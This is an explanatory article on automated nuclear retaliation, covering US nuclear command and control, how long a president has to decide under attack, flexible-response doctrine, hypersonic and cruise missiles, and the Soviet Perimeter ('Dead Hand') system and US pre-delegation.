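# Automated nuclear retaliation and the case for using AI to keep a flexible response when decision time is short

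## What are nuclear retaliation and flexible response, and why do they compete for time?

Nuclear retaliation is the use of nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack. It is automated when a machine, once someone has switched it on, can start the response without a further human decision. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead. Since 2019, a few American strategists have argued that the United States may need its own AI-based system. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and they doubt that a president could understand an attack and choose a fitting response before the warheads land.

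Since the 1960s, American doctrine has included flexible response, which gives leaders a range of graded military options so that they can match retaliation to the attack instead of choosing between an all-out strike and no response. This is more demanding than simply retaliating, because a president with several options has to learn more about the attack than a president with only one.

### First and second strikes

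A first strike is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is the attacked country's retaliation. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines deterrence as preventing attack by ensuring that any aggressor would suffer unacceptable consequences. If a first strike could disarm a country, that country could not retaliate, and its threat to do so would be empty. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation made this argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) counts it among the works that put the survival of forces and command links at the centre of American nuclear strategy.

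Planners express the same idea as a formula. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, the probability that a weapon arrives and detonates in the target area is

PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

where WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PLS (prelaunch survivability) is the chance that it survives an enemy strike, and PTP is the chance that it gets through the enemy's defences. Take a missile with a reliability of 0.9 and no defences in its way; the numbers here are invented. If only one silo in ten would survive the attack, the missile's chance of arriving is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1, or 9 percent. Put the same missile on a submarine that the enemy cannot find, so that PLS is close to 1, and the chance is about 90 percent.

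Missiles in silos are vulnerable because silos don't move, so an attacker can learn their positions years in advance. The handbook lists silos among the typical targets of a "counterforce" attack, one directed at military capabilities. Silos became more vulnerable in the 1970s, as missiles with several independently aimed warheads spread. In theory, one missile with ten warheads could put two on each of five silos, so the side that fired first might destroy five missiles by using one. A submarine on patrol is harder to target because it has no fixed position. Bombers fall between the two because they can leave their bases, but only if someone orders them to take off in time.

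Another way to keep a silo missile from being destroyed is to fire it before the attack arrives, which is called launch under attack. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, reports that some analysts regard this as the foremost US option of the Cold War, but adds that a president could delay because missiles on submarines might well survive. Dumbacher states more firmly in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US forces can withstand an initial attack, and that policy allows the president to "ride out" a strike and retaliate with what remains. The pressure to respond within minutes therefore comes mainly from the vulnerability of the silos and the danger that an attack will destroy the means of giving orders.

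### Detect, decide, direct

Those means are called NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. They are the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and orders nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems. The Pentagon divides their work into five functions, including planning and maintaining forces. A shorter division, which comes from advocates of automation, is more useful for the minutes of an attack. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, a 2019 article, the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin imagine a system that "detects, decides, and directs".

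Satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars track it later in its flight. Using two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, is called dual phenomenology. Staff combine the sensor data with intelligence, check them by voice with the sensor sites, and pass them to the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, who judges how likely it is that North America is under attack.

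The president decides on an emergency conference call, where the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders present the assessment and explain the available options. A military aide stays nearby with a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, to draw up another. Designing a response to the specific attack takes longer than choosing one from the book.

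To direct the nuclear forces, the president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries and gives the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which send it to silos, bombers and submarines. If an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground, aircraft can relay the order, and one type can launch the silo missiles itself.

Only the president can authorise nuclear use. He may take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Officers may question whether an order is legal, though the Congressional Research Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to a refusal. The government first wrote down the rule of sole presidential authority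 in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. The basis for the rule is less settled. The Congressional Research Service derives it from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition.

Nuclear forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order and must never launch without one, and these requirements conflict. During the Cold War, Hays recounts, one command assessed attacks and another carried out the response, which reduced the risk of automatic or accidental launch. A single machine that detected an attack, decided on the response and directed it would combine functions that planners had deliberately separated.

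### From massive retaliation to flexible response

NATO relied on nuclear weapons from the beginning. Pedlow's *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969* explains that most Western planners thought the alliance greatly inferior to the Soviet bloc in conventional strength, while the United States led in nuclear weapons. In the 1950s this reasoning led to massive retaliation, the threat to answer a major Soviet attack with a full nuclear strike. The policy was cheap, and the threat was believable as long as the Soviet Union could not respond with a comparable strike. Kugler's *The Great Strategy Debate* describes how the Soviet Union began to acquire a nuclear force that no American strike could eliminate. Carrying out the threat would then have invited the destruction of American cities.

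Critics also thought the threat was useless against minor aggression. Time's *Our Real Strength* quotes an American official of the early 1960s who warned that a country with only big weapons would have to choose between "the risk of general war and a political retreat" whenever an opponent tried something small.

The war plan that President Kennedy inherited in 1961 left little room to tailor the American response to what an attacker had done or why. The size of the response depended essentially on the amount of warning. With an hour's notice, nearly 900 bombers and missiles would carry almost 1,500 weapons; with 28 hours, about 2,300 would carry about 3,400. All the weapons were meant for one list of targets, which mixed air and missile bases with cities in the Soviet Union and China.

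Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, set out to change this. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes studies early in his tenure that led the Joint Chiefs to call a survivable system of command "an absolute prerequisite of controlled response". In a commencement address at the University of Michigan in June 1962 (*McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*), he argued that if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should aim to destroy the enemy's military forces, not its civilian population. The speech caused a furor, and he soon played the idea down.

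"Flexible response" had a second meaning in those years. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a digest of official records, the Kennedy White House used the phrase for a policy of making the first response without nuclear weapons. The meaning that matters most for automated retaliation is the one in McNamara's Michigan speech, which concerned how to use nuclear weapons once a nuclear war had begun.

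NATO's version covered both. The alliance adopted it in December 1967 after long argument, and Macintyre, in *NATO nuclear strategy and the adoption of ‘flexible response’*, calls the outcome a compromise: West Germans could accept neither a failure of deterrence nor a conventional battle on their own territory. NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/3* (1968) provides for three types of response:

- direct defence, which means defeating the aggression at the level on which the enemy has chosen to fight;
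- deliberate escalation, which means raising the scope and intensity of combat by steps, for instance by opening another front, by a demonstrative nuclear explosion or by selective nuclear strikes on military targets;
- general nuclear response, which means massive strikes on nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry.

The planners wanted an aggressor to be unable to predict which of these responses he would meet. Their document distinguishes eight kinds of hostile action, from an all-out nuclear attack down to threats and military demonstrations. It also sets a basic objective of identifying the scale of any aggression "as quickly as possible", which massive retaliation had largely not required.

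In the 1970s the United States carried the idea further into its plans for nuclear war. The Nixon administration directed planners in 1974 to prepare limited nuclear options, and Hays describes a growing worry that decade that Soviet leaders might fight a limited nuclear war or try to kill the American leadership at the outset. President Carter's Presidential Directive 59 (1980) called for flexible targeting, enduring command links, and leaders who could survive to use them. Whether anyone could keep a nuclear war limited is disputed. The United States kept the limited options, and later reviews have reportedly added more, some of them non-nuclear.

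A flexible response requires a leader to know more about an attack than massive retaliation does. To order massive retaliation, a leader needs to know little more than that a major Soviet attack is under way. To choose a flexible response, the leader also needs to know the attack's size, because three warheads and three hundred call for different replies, and its origin, because the United States now faces several nuclear-armed rivals. The leader also needs some idea of the attack's aim. Warheads heading for missile fields may be an attempt to disarm the United States, while a single explosion over the sea may be a warning. A president who mistakes one for the other may start the war that the graded options were meant to avoid. Sensors can count missiles and plot their courses, but the leader has to infer the attacker's aim.

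### Kinds of AI and degrees of delegation

Programs called artificial intelligence work in very different ways. A rule-based program follows instructions its programmers wrote beforehand, such as "if satellite and radar both report a launch, sound the alarm". Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that such a program is consistent and that others can replicate its results, because it follows the same rules each time. However, it handles situations its programmers did not foresee poorly.

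In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, such as sensor recordings with and without a missile, and adjust it until it sorts them correctly, rather than writing the rule themselves. The usual form today is the neural network, a large set of simple calculations with settings tuned during training. A network can find patterns that no one could have spelled out, but it is hard to tell how it reached a result. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) reports broad agreement among its experts that such systems are brittle, meaning that they may fail badly in conditions only slightly different from those of their training.

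A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise intelligence reports or write an argument for one war plan over another. A real system could combine all of these. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 of artificial intelligence with "predetermined response decisions". The phrase most naturally means that people choose the responses in advance and the machine identifies which case has arisen.

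How much people delegate to a machine is separate from how the machine works internally. A machine might only inform, for example by reporting that 240 warheads are heading for the missile fields. It might also recommend a particular prepared plan as the best reply, or it might send the order itself. Messmer observes that military AI today mostly supports human decisions, but adds that people may have too little time to assess what a machine recommends. Informing is also hard to separate from recommending, because a program that shows the president three plans out of twenty has already made part of the choice. With a machine that acts, people make their decision when they approve its instructions and switch it on, before there is any attack to judge.

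### Why a measured response takes time

Waiting would give a president better information about most aspects of an apparent attack. Radar confirms or contradicts the satellite warning, the warheads' paths narrow down their targets, and the first explosions, or their absence, show whether the attack is real. As the Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out, a president must consider that the warning may come from a technical failure or a cyberattack, and nobody can take back an order to launch. But if the attack is real, each minute of waiting leaves less time to respond before it destroys the silo missiles and perhaps kills the president.

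The seriousness of the conflict depends on the size of the attack. The president can usually wait during a small attack, because most of the American forces would survive it. A massive attack leaves the least time but also the least need for a subtle response. The problem would be much smaller if the president could tell at once which was coming, but telling them apart is part of the judgement and uses up the same minutes. Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in 2024 in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, where they said nobody knows whether the present system would let a president make a "timely and accurate decision to retaliate".

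## How long does a leader have to decide, and is the time shrinking?

The decision window is the time between a usable warning of attack and the last moment an order can still take effect as intended. Its length depends on how fast the weapon flies, how soon sensors detect it, and what the leader wants the order to achieve. A president who wants to fire the silo missiles before warheads hit them has minutes, while one who only wants to be sure of retaliating may have much longer. Most published timetables describe the first case.

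### The budget in minutes

Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer who became a nuclear disarmament specialist at Princeton, produced the most detailed of these timetables. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) follows an attack by land-based Russian missiles from launch to impact. His figures are in the left-hand column of the table below.

The right-hand column is derived from Blair's figures and is not a timetable he published. It assumes that a missile fired from a submarine off the American coast arrives in about 15 minutes. It also uses the fastest times in Blair's earlier article, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), which are 30 seconds for the briefing and five minutes from the president's order for all the silo missiles to be launched.

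| Step | Land-based missile (minutes after launch) | Submarine-launched missile (minutes after launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the hot exhaust | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Warning crews check the data and report their confidence | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Staff reach the president and dial in advisers | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–9.5 |
| President decides | 10–17 | 9.5–10 |
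| Pentagon sends the order, crews launch the silo missiles | 17–27 | 10–15 |
| First warheads explode | 27–30 | about 15 |
| Time left for the decision | 7 minutes | half a minute |

If the missiles are launched from land, ground radars pick them up between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is already deliberating. A submarine launch leaves no separate time for radar confirmation, which has to come during the call or the briefing.

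The half-minute estimate depends on the assumptions. If the president is beside a secure telephone and waits for nobody else, most of the five minutes set aside for the call become time to think, for a total of about five and a half minutes. But if the launch takes ten minutes, as in Blair's 2019 timetable, the order has to go out by minute 5, when staff may still be setting up the call. In either case, advisers may not be on the line. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, advisers were often not notified in time, and that sometimes the president and the head of Strategic Command were alone on the call.

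Estimates of how long the president would have to decide during a 30-minute attack also differ. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who writes in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have two to three minutes at best, once officials have worked out whether the alarm is false. Blair's 2018 article gives six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, and The Japan Times (2017) quotes him as saying ten at most. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, a guide to the launch procedure, gives fewer than ten minutes, after a briefing that may last less than one.

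The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how long the other steps take. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, allows two minutes for launching the silo missiles, which leaves 28 of the 30 minutes for everything else. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives under five minutes for the Minuteman II, an older missile. Several of the people who publish these estimates criticize prompt launch and so have a reason to stress how short the window is. But advocates of automation use a similar number. In their 2019 article, Lowther and McGiffin write that a president may have six minutes at most.

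Faster computers could shorten some of these steps, such as the three minutes that crews spend checking the first data, or the preparation of the briefing. The defence analysts Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect that automation, used properly, can give decision-makers more time in a crisis (*A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). On Blair's figures the gain would be a few minutes, which is a lot for a president who has half a minute. But automation can't shorten the wait for a warhead to rise above a radar's horizon, or the time it takes to wake a president and bring him to the telephone.

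### Do new weapons shorten the window?

Flight times have fallen sharply before. Lowther and McGiffin recall that Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, that land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and that submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15. They argue that the time is shrinking again, and that it may soon be impossible to detect an attack, decide and direct the forces in time. They blame hypersonic glide vehicles, hypersonic cruise missiles and stealthy cruise missiles. These weapons affect the time a leader has to decide in very different ways.

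They quote the Pentagon's 2019 *Missile Defense Review*, which warns that such weapons "challenge our existing defensive systems". That warning is about shooting missiles down, not how long a president has to think. A weapon does not arrive sooner because it can dodge interceptors, and American defences could not stop a large Russian attack with ordinary ballistic missiles either.

#### Hypersonic glide vehicles

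A large rocket carries a glide vehicle up and releases it to glide through the upper atmosphere towards its target. Lowther and McGiffin give its speed as near Mach 20, which is roughly 6 kilometres a second at that height. At a constant 6 kilometres a second, a 10,000-kilometre flight would take about 28 minutes, but the air slows the vehicle all the way, so the real flight would take longer. A ballistic missile covers the same distance in about 30 minutes, most of it in space, where there is no air to slow it. The glide vehicle therefore saves little or no time over intercontinental range.

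Satellites should also see the launch as early as they see any other, because the rocket is of the same kind. The difference comes later, when the radars take over. A radar cannot see below the horizon, and the greatest distance at which it can see an object at height *h* is

d = √(2Rh + h²)

where R is the radius of the Earth, about 6,371 kilometres. A ballistic warhead 1,000 kilometres up is visible from about 3,700 kilometres away. A glide vehicle at 50 kilometres, a plausible height for gliding, is visible from about 800 kilometres, which it covers in a little over two minutes. It can also turn, so its early course says less about where it will land.

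A glide vehicle therefore leaves the president about as much time as before, but with less information for much of it. Radar confirms the attack later, and the target stays uncertain for longer. Not knowing the target especially matters for flexible response, because the target is one of the main clues to the attacker's aim. Better sensors could provide some of this information sooner. Hays describes new satellites, including a Missile Defense Agency sensor designed to track hypersonic as well as ballistic weapons.

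#### Hypersonic cruise missiles

A hypersonic cruise missile is powered all the way to its target. Lowther and McGiffin quote Rich Moore, an engineer at RAND, as saying that it may take six minutes from launch to impact. They say the missile flies at Mach 5 and at up to 100,000 feet, or about 30 kilometres. At Mach 5, roughly 1.5 kilometres a second, it would cover about 540 kilometres in six minutes. It would need almost two hours to travel 10,000 kilometres, far longer than a ballistic missile would.

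The six-minute figure therefore applies to a launch from close by. Hays similarly allows 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks but "only minutes" for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic ones. To hit Washington in six minutes with a Mach 5 weapon, an aircraft, ship or submarine would have to come within about 540 kilometres of the city. The silos are harder to reach in that time because even the westernmost, in Montana, are more than 800 kilometres from the Pacific, or about nine minutes at the same speed.

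By the same horizon formula, a radar near the target could in principle detect an object at an altitude of 30 kilometres from about 620 kilometres away, far enough to cover the whole six-minute flight. In practice, the radar might detect such a small object later or be facing the wrong way. This weapon could shorten the decision time in an attack on the capital or a coastal command post by getting close to the target, as missile submarines have done for decades.

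#### Stealthy cruise missiles

Most land-attack cruise missiles fly slower than sound. At 900 kilometres an hour, one would take 36 minutes to cover the 540 kilometres that a hypersonic missile covers in six. But it may fly 50 metres above the ground, where the horizon hides it from a ground radar until it is about 25 kilometres away, and its shape and materials weaken the radar echo. It also lacks the large, hot exhaust that lets satellites detect a ballistic missile.

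Blair, who opposed launch on warning, agrees with the advocates of automation about this danger. In his timetable, he notes that stealthy cruise missiles from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably go undetected all the way to their targets. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, examined a 2011 Strategic Command manual on missile warning in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). He doubts that a system focused on ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones. Lowther and McGiffin fear that an enemy would use such weapons first, to destroy key points in the command network.

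The possibility of an undetected cruise missile attack is the strongest part of the case that warning is getting worse, but it gives little support to making decisions faster. If no sensor detects the missile, leaders have no time to decide before impact, and faster analysis can't help because there is no data to analyse. Machine learning might find a faint trace of a cruise missile in data that a sensor has already recorded. Otherwise the remedies are new sensors, or forces and command links that can survive a surprise attack. The first warning might be an explosion, which American satellites also have instruments to detect.

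#### More launches to judge

The growing number of missile launches may reduce leaders' decision time more than faster weapons do. Blair writes that during the Cold War even close calls did not reach the president, whereas in the decade before 2018 staff notified presidents several times of ambiguous threats. He argues that there are more launches to track and that it has become harder to tell which are dangerous, so the emergency procedure has to start earlier and with less certainty. The workload has kept growing. DVIDS's *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony*, a military news release, reports that the American centre handled more than 7,700 missile events under one departing commander, amid a 76 percent increase in operations. Faster processing could plausibly help sort large numbers of launches.

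### Neighbours with nuclear weapons

For India and Pakistan the window has always been short, whatever the missile. A ballistic missile that flies a short distance on the most efficient path stays in the air for roughly

T = √(2R/g)

where R here is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart, which gives a little over six minutes. A missile fired at a target 300 kilometres away would take about four. The formula ignores the air and the time the rocket burns, but the order of magnitude is right. Six minutes into Blair's American timetable, staff are still dialling in the advisers.

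Short missile flights also change how warning works. Hayes found that the American manual has separate rules for strategic warning of attacks on North America and theatre warning of shorter-range missiles in a region. The rules require strategic warning to be unambiguous, but they allow more false reports in theatre warning for the sake of speed, because the troops under attack have so little time to take cover. A nuclear warning in South Asia would combine the short flight times of theatre warning with the stakes of strategic warning. In May 2025, according to DVIDS, India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for the first time, during a four-day conflict.

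Neither government would have time to carry out anything like the American procedure before impact, so each must either rely mainly on weapons that survive a first strike or decide its response in advance. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most worried about losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Short flight times could add to that worry, but only if a first strike could destroy the weapons or the people who control them.

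### The silo deadline and the retaliation deadline

The American timetables above all measure the time left before warheads reach the silos, but the United States can still retaliate after that. Even in Blair's 2019 timetable, which describes a plan built for speed, much of the retaliation comes after the attack has landed. Russian warheads begin to explode by minute 30, American submarines begin to fire between minutes 35 and 40, and bombers based in the United States release their weapons after 8 to 12 hours. Blair wrote in 2018 that submarines can wait months for an order.

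In 2018 Congress ordered a study of how to give the president more time, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried it out. For the resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) interviewed 33 experts and tested their ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. They say that many of their conclusions are subjective. They find that the pressure on a president to use weapons before losing them would apply mainly to silo missiles. It would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, a scenario they consider extremely unlikely.

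Chambers and colleagues add that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. Blair disputes that this policy governs what would happen, quoting General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said the military had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair says exercises in 2018 still put presidents under this pressure. The two accounts can both be true, since a president may be free to wait while everyone on the call expects an immediate answer. In that case, procedure creates part of the urgency, and a government could change the procedure or adopt a posture that removes the silo deadline.

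The retaliation deadline depends on whether someone with authority survives and can still reach the forces. Chambers and colleagues warn that a president who thought the command system was fragile, or did not expect to survive, might feel pressure to give the order early. Blair calls that system acutely vulnerable. If they are right, the retaliation deadline could also come within minutes, even if the submarines are safe.

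Lowther and McGiffin propose having AI choose the response because the time to decide is shrinking, but these two deadlines affect that proposal differently. Chambers and colleagues think the most likely reason for prompt American nuclear use is that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons in a regional war. A graded reply matters greatly in that case, and they expect the pressure to build over hours or a few days, with no fixed moment by which the president must decide. Flexible response is harder to keep in a small, fast strike on Washington. Such a strike might involve only a few warheads, so an all-out reply could be a terrible mistake, yet the strike could kill the president before he had chosen any reply. Chambers and colleagues call an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrisome threat in terms of decision time.

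## Has nuclear retaliation been automated before?

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear retaliation with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which it built in the 1970s and 1980s. Witnesses disagree about whether Perimeter could only pass on a launch order after the leaders had died, or could also issue one without a human. The United States and Britain also prepared for the loss of their leaders, mostly by giving officers authority or instructions in advance.

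Strategists call an attack on the leadership "decapitation", and both superpowers feared it. Blair (2014) describes formerly top-secret American studies, which all concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the political and military leadership and destroy the means of sending launch orders. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, recorded similar fears in Moscow when they interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, told them that the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could only have been aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

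### How Perimeter works

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, later described its internal checks to Wired magazine. Together with the Pentagon interviews, their accounts give roughly this sequence:

1. The system stays off in peacetime. In a crisis the General Staff, the highest military body, switches it on by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker, probably one about 65 kilometres south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
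2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, listed light, radioactivity and overpressure, which is the sudden jump in air pressure that a blast causes. Other witnesses added ground shock.
3. Equipment checks whether the bunker still has a link to the General Staff. In Yarynich's version, if the link survives and no further sign of attack appears for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because living leaders can give the order themselves.
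4. If the sensors have registered explosions and the link is dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in the bunker.
5. The bunker radios the order through a buried antenna to command missiles up to about 1,000 kilometres away. A command missile carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. It launches automatically and broadcasts for about 30 minutes as it flies over the missile fields, and the nuclear missiles that receive its signal fire.

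Command missiles are useful because an attack would wreck cables and ground antennas, while a transmitter high above the Earth can reach receivers thousands of kilometres away. Korobushin said that the command missiles' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for ordinary missile silos. According to Blair, the signal goes directly to the nuclear missiles, including those on trucks, and can bypass their local crews.

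Blair also identified a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The launches looked unremarkable. In his account, the General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the radio station near Moscow then launched a command missile from a test site. The command missile relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy nuclear missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

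Requiring several signals at once protects against some errors. An earthquake, for example, can shake the ground and cut a cable, but it does not produce a flash or radioactivity. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin replied only that the system was not on. An accidental nuclear explosion near the headquarters would be harder to distinguish from an attack, because it could trip every sensor and cut the link at the same moment. Retaliation would then be a mistake even though the sensors had correctly detected an explosion. A RAND study of inadvertent nuclear war treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of its three main scenarios.

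### Does a human have to give the order?

The witnesses broadly agree about the command missiles but disagree about what happens in the bunker. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else is automatic. Korobushin told Hines that nobody needed to push a button.

Fresh Air's *'Dead Hand' Re-Examines The Cold War Arms Race* (2009) reports that the journalist David Hoffman had access to secret Kremlin documents for his book *The Dead Hand*. In his account, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system, thought it crazy, and instead put three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker to decide whether to launch. Daily Kos (2009) gives a very similar description, in which three or four officers work through a checklist to confirm that the switch is on, that they have lost contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that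 there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rejects the claim that Perimeter is automatic. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, Podvig (2006) describes it as a communication system that uses rockets to carry orders when other lines are gone. He says "Dead Hand" is the name of a different system, which the Soviet Union never built.

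The Pentagon interviews contain the same disagreement. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said the military had deployed the trigger for use in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, of a Soviet missile research institute, said engineers had designed an automatic version but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov is right, Korobushin helped to stop the automatic system and later told the Americans that one existed.

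Korobushin's testimony has other weaknesses. The record comes from notes of a conversation of about an hour. The interviewers generally tried to question people separately so that they would not influence each other, but this conversation took place in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. He was another of the witnesses who said the system was operational, so the two men's statements are not fully independent.

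The best evidence against a fully automatic system is a 1985 Central Committee document that Podvig published. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department responsible for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top leadership would activate in a crisis, had not received adequate attention. He is unlikely to have written this if such a system were already in operation. The Soviet Union could have built one later, but the 1984 test does not show that it had one earlier, because the two launches the Americans saw would have looked the same whether an officer or an automatic system had issued the order.

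The evidence therefore suggests that a human crew was involved, at least until 1985. Blair also softened his description, and in 2007 the writer Ron Rosenbaum quoted him as calling the retaliation "semi-automatic". It is less clear how much the crew would decide. Officers following a three-item checklist were not asked to judge who had attacked or what response would be wise, though they could still refuse to launch.

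### Why the Soviet Union built it and kept it secret

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely because a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that his death would not prevent retaliation.

| What the leader does | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launches at once | Retaliates with most of the missiles | Starts a nuclear war |
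| Waits without Perimeter | May die before ordering retaliation | Avoids war |
| Switches on Perimeter and waits | Surviving missiles can retaliate | Avoids war, unless Perimeter also fails |

Perimeter helps with the retaliation deadline but not the silo deadline. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, acknowledged in 2018 that few missiles would be left for it to launch after a first strike.

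Soviet planners kept preparing to launch before impact, and Korobushin said the whole command system served this kind of launch. He said satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before the warheads landed, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, which left the leaders nearly 13 minutes to decide after radar confirmation. Yarynich's argument shows what Perimeter made possible, but it is weaker evidence of what a Soviet leader would have done.

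Secrecy reduced the system's value as a deterrent. In Slate's summary of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet machine automatically explodes some 50 bombs if its sensors detect a nuclear attack on Soviet soil. The Soviet leaders have not yet announced it, so it cannot discourage anyone from attacking. Belyakov saw the same problem and wrote that his automated system should come "with a notification to the adversary".

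Moscow made no such announcement about Perimeter. When Blair described it publicly in 1993, some American intelligence officials doubted him, according to a New York Times report in the Roanoke Times (1993). Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, said his instinct was that the Russians "wouldn't do that", though he thought it unwise to rule it out. An American leader who had never heard of Perimeter might have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. But Perimeter could still serve Yarynich's purpose in secret, because only the Soviet leaders had to know about it to feel able to wait.

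Russia now admits that Perimeter exists. It entered service in 1986 according to the defence ministry's website, cited in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), though other accounts give 1985. The commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty, and Yesin said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems in general. Ryabikhin also mentions a claim that artificial intelligence software is now at the centre of Perimeter, but calls it unconfirmed and says the system's capabilities are unknown.

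### How the United States and Britain prepared

American presidents used pre-delegation, giving someone below the head of state advance authority to order nuclear use. Blair writes that successive presidents gave conditional authority to senior and mid-grade generals and admirals. The Soviet leadership found this unacceptable in a political system built on central control, so it automated retaliation instead. But if Hoffman and Yarynich are right about the crew, Perimeter is also a form of pre-delegation, in which a machine determines when a few duty officers receive the authority.

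President Eisenhower issued secret instructions in 1957 that let some commanders use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if they could not reach him. Kennedy left them in force, and Johnson approved a similar version in 1964. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, Pacific Command in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day, and its commander passed the authority to lower-ranking officers, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

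By Blair's account, commanders could order retaliation under conditions like Perimeter's, if they had lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Human commanders can notice a mistake that a sensor would miss, but can also make mistakes themselves. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that pre-delegation might frustrate a first strike but would raise the risk of unauthorised use, or of use by someone confused in battle.

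The United States also kept these arrangements secret, and did not officially confirm them until 1998. Ellsberg pointed out that the secrecy made little sense, since an enemy had to know about the delegation to be deterred by it. Blair later wrote that President Clinton had quietly reduced pre-delegation around 1993. In 2016 an advisory board to the State Department wrote that there was none, except possibly when leaders cannot be reached. The rule that only the president can authorise nuclear use has therefore had exceptions, and may still have one.

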